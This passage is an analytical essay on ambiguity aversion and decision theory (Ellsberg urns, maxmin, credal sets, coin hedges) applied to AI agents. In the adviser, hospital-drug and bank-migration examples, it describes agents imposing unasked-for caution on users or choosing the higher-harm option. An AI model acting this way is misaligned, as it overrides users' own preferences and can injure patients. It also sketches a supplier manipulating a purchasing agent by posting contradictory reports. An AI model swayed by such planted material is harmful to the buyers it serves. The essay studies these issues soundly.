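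Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, found dominated choices in a setting closer to Ellsberg's. Subjects could bet on white from an urn with a 49% chance of white, or on green or yellow from an urn that held those two colours in unknown proportions. Before the bet, the experimenters would draw and replace two balls from the unknown urn. Subjects said in advance how they would bet after each possible pair.

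Someone who bets on white whenever the pair is mixed would do better to bet on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn holds, so these bets win half the time, compared with 49% for white. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose rules that another rule beats in this way, though the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the share is 46% to 83%). Of the 17 who bet on white after a mixed pair, 15 said they would also have done so with no draws, so they probably preferred known odds, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

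A language model that learns from human choices may learn this too. If it copies those choices faithfully, it will sometimes avoid an unknown urn that can only improve its odds, which neither expected utility nor any standard model of ambiguity aversion supports. Developers therefore can't defend a model's preference for known odds just by saying that people share it. They could test the preference by having the model choose between the two-ball gamble with an unknown urn and a known 49% chance of the same prize. A maxmin agent that understands the draws would choose the urn, while a model that has learned to avoid the word "unknown" would choose the 49% chance.

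### Claiming to know too much

Defenders of ambiguity aversion start from an agent's evidence. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information, any choice of a single probability is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. The philosopher Isaac Levi had argued since the 1970s that an agent need not settle on one probability when its evidence doesn't favour one over the others.

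Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another, so an agent can satisfy them all and still be deluded. *Rationality of Belief* describes a student who is certain of being a supremely gifted economist. After failing an exam, the student updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that the professors aren't clever enough to see it. Gilboa and colleagues want beliefs to have some justification as well as coherence, and they accept that the two can conflict. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* they add that the axioms are more compelling when the possible states arise naturally, like the horses in a race, than when an analyst has to construct them.

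A Bayesian can answer that a credal set needs justifying too. The label on urn C justifies its range, but the designers of a coding agent have no comparable evidence of how far compatibility may fall at a new customer. If they use a range, they have two hard-to-defend numbers instead of one. Unlike a single figure, though, a range shows readers that the designers were unsure.

There is also some evidence that careful people make Ellsberg's choices on purpose. RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* summarises a 2017 study by Hong, Ratchford and Sagi, who gave subjects a harder version of the puzzle with packs of cards and paid slightly more for the unknown bet. Those who understood it poorly chose more or less at random. More than two thirds of those who understood it well still avoided the unknown bet. Of those who understood it well, 69% preferred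 not to assign a probability, and 84% of these were ambiguity-averse, compared with 31% of those who did assign one. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, also found that the aversion persisted regardless of how sophisticated the subjects were. Neither study presented its subjects with the referee and the $1 ticket.

### Keeping to the plan

The sure-loss argument is weaker against software than against people. An agent that could commit in advance to betting on black would never pay $1 for nothing. A person may find it hard to commit this way, but a designer can fix a program's policy before it runs. The infra-Bayesian update gets the same result by keeping a record of what the agent would have earned if the ball had been yellow.

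Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply with an example about money already spent. Suppose that yellow pays nothing unless the agent buys cover beforehand, which makes it pay $100. At a price of $30, the agent buys cover and plans to bet on black, because the combination is worth $36.67 after the cost, while betting on red without cover is worth $33.33. At $40, it doesn't buy cover and plans to bet on red. In both cases, the referee then says "not yellow". The cover no longer matters and the remaining bets are identical, but the agent that bought it bets on black and the one that didn't bets on red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this the familiar error of letting a sunk cost influence a decision. A defender can say that the black bet was half of a hedge, and that a hedge is useless if abandoned midway. Either way, the behavior makes an AI system harder to audit, because two copies with the same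 information would act differently and the auditor would need their histories to explain why.

Another solution is to change the credal set. Hanany and Klibanoff propose that the agent discard whichever distributions would make it reverse its plan. In the three-colour urn, it ignores every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. With 15, the chance of black after learning the ball is not yellow is 15/45, equal to red's worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to switch. But it had no evidence against the discarded mixtures and would have kept them if it hadn't bought cover, so its beliefs about the urn depend on what it bought.

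The designer could instead enlarge the set until it is rectangular, as in most robust Markov decision processes. The agent then combines any possible chance of yellow with any possible chance of red given "not yellow". Its worst case for "black or yellow" becomes an urn with 90 red balls and no others, so it plans to bet on red from the start and keeps to that plan. The agent is consistent only because it treats this urn as possible, even though it knows that exactly 30 balls are red.

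In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that these odd results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. On this view, turning down information is like any other way of binding one's future self. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't accept the comparison, because smokers who flush away their cigarettes can't reason themselves out of the craving, whereas an agent that dislikes the choices its view of the uncertainty leads to can revise that view.

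### Tossing a coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a coin can turn unknown odds into known ones. With Kuzmics and colleagues' urns, someone who bets on green after heads and on yellow after tails has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture, compared with 49% for a bet on white. Raiffa meant this as an argument against Ellsberg's choices, but defenders of those choices can use it too, because an ambiguity-averse agent with a coin can avoid ambiguity without accepting a lower chance of winning.

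Once the coin lands on heads, though, the agent has a bet on green with unknown odds. It would prefer to toss again, and may end up betting on white instead. The hedge works only if the agent commits to following the result of the toss. If it can always do so, its aversion to ambiguity no longer serves a purpose, because any choice that conflicts with subjective expected utility (SEU) would also violate dominance.

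Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people accept the argument once they have heard it. Some subjects could choose a coin bet, which the experimenters would carry out, and others could not. Some also watched short videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever colour the ball is. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown. The table gives the share who bet on white.

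| Explanation | No coin bet on offer | Coin bet on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 45% | 37% |
| First video only | 27% | 29% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

After both videos, bets on white were much less common among people who could commit to a coin than among those who could not. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as support for ambiguity aversion, because subjects moved towards white where that fits the models and away from it where it doesn't. Each movement is less certain than the gap between them. With 44 to 60 people in each group, the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance, and the researchers decided to compare the two columns only after seeing the data. The middle row also shows that, without a real coin, the direction depended on which arguments people heard, and 23% still chose a bet that was worse whatever the urn held.

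A program can commit to following a coin flip more easily than a person can, provided the flip comes from a proper random number generator. Ansari found that one language model chose 17 almost every time, so that model would be a poor random number generator.

### Many copies of one agent

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, and they will tend to make the same choice. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (2025) shows why this matters. For a single bet that pays $1 or nothing, with an average chance m of winning, the variance is m(1 − m) however unsure the agent is about the true chance. Not knowing the odds adds no variance to one bet. For n bets on the same unknown urn, the variance of the total is

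n·m(1 − m) + n(n − 1)·Var(p),

where Var(p) measures how unsure the agent is about the urn. Let 1,000 copies each bet on red, replacing the ball every time. With a half-and-half urn they win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 70 red balls out of 100, the average is still 500 but the standard deviation is about 200, because nearly all the outcomes are close to 300 or close to 700.

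A developer who needs at least 400 wins should prefer the known urn, even with no aversion to ambiguity, because ordinary risk aversion about the total number of wins is reason enough. That reason doesn't apply if the developer only wants the most wins on average.

Running many copies of an AI system can also remove the ambiguity. If 500 copies bet on red and 500 on black, they win 500 bets on average whatever the urn holds, with a standard deviation of under 16. Most real choices have no opposite bet. A coding agent, for example, can't gain from an upgrade failing. But its developer can have ten copies try the upgrade while the rest wait for the results, which a single agent with one decision to make can't do.

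### Choosing for someone else

An AI adviser's attitude to ambiguity may differ from its user's. Dembo and colleagues found that attitudes also vary between people, so no single setting would suit everyone. Philosophers also disagree about what is permissible when choosing for others. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve have developed a moral theory for choices under severe uncertainty. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2020) applies this theory to health ethics, then challenges its central principle with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's puzzle.

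*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. An adviser could use this distinction. Suppose between 85% and 90% of a customer's programs are compatible with a new library. Upgrading saves 5.5 to 7 minutes on average and patching saves 5, so the adviser can recommend upgrading to anyone who wants to save time. If the range is 70% to 90%, upgrading saves between 1 and 7 minutes, and the better choice depends on the user's attitude to ambiguity. The adviser can report the range and ask which option the user prefers. Silently applying the maxmin rule would impose the adviser's own caution on the user, and reporting only the midpoint of 80% would hide the reason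 for hesitating.

### Permanent harm

An expected-utility agent avoids permanent harm without ambiguity aversion if its designers assign the harm a large enough loss. If deleting a customer's records counts as a loss of 1,000 minutes, the coding agent should upgrade only if the chance of deletion is below 0.2%. If the designers know only that this chance is at most 1%, a maxmin agent patches instead, and so does an SEU agent whose estimate is 0.5%. Ambiguity aversion changes the choice only if the SEU agent's estimate is below 0.2%.

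Ambiguity aversion may be most useful when the possible harm is permanent. If an upgrade has never deleted records, a 0.1% estimate that it will is the kind of number Gilboa and colleagues call arbitrary, and after a deletion it is too late to correct the estimate. The argument is weaker when mistakes are reversible, because an agent often learns the odds by trying the unknown option. Even when harm would be permanent, the agent must be willing to learn. If it declined to test the upgrade on a copy of the records when it could, because the result might upset its plan, its caution would make it more dangerous.

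### Opponents who expect caution

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, following the game theorist Roger Myerson and others, suggest that people avoid unknown urns because they are used to opponents who can tamper with the odds, and that they misapply this caution to experiments where nobody can. The caution is sensible when the person offering a bet can fill the urn after hearing which colour you want, because you should then expect few balls of that colour. An AI agent that negotiates with strangers or reads web pages written by people who want to influence it will meet such opponents more often than a laboratory subject does. But it can be careful without being ambiguity averse, because an SEU agent that understands the opponent's motives will also expect few winning balls.

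Opponents can also exploit predictable caution. Suppose one supplier's part fails 20% of the time and a rival's fails somewhere between 5% and 15% of the time. A maxmin purchasing agent buys from the rival. The first supplier then posts many contradictory reports about the rival's part online, until the agent's range for its failure rate widens to between 5% and 30%. The agent now buys from the first supplier, because the rival's worst case is above 20%. An SEU agent that used the midpoint of the range would have raised its estimate from 10% to 17.5% and stayed with the rival. The $1 ticket works in the same way, and a seller who found one copy of an agent willing to buy it could sell it to all the other copies.

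### When the known option is the harmful one

Caution about unknown odds can lead an AI system to choose the option with more expected harm. Suppose a hospital's AI system has to recommend one of two drugs that work equally well. The old drug damages the kidneys of 10% of patients. The new one does so in somewhere between 2% and 14%, with a best estimate of 8%. A maxmin agent compares the worst cases, 10% and 14%, and recommends the old drug. Among 1,000 patients, the old drug would injure about 100, while the best estimate for the new drug is 80.

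The hospital's knowledge could also be reversed. Suppose a large trial has shown that the new drug harms 10% of patients, while doctors have prescribed the old one for decades without anyone counting the harms, so its rate could be anywhere from 2% to 14%. The same agent now recommends the new drug. It chooses the better-measured drug, whether old or new, and in both of these cases that drug has the higher expected harm.

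Stopping can also be the option with unknown odds. A coding agent halfway through moving a bank's records may know that finishing the job loses data 1% of the time but have no idea what happens if it stops. A maxmin agent would finish the job. Designers who want it to stop and ask an engineer have to build in that preference separately.
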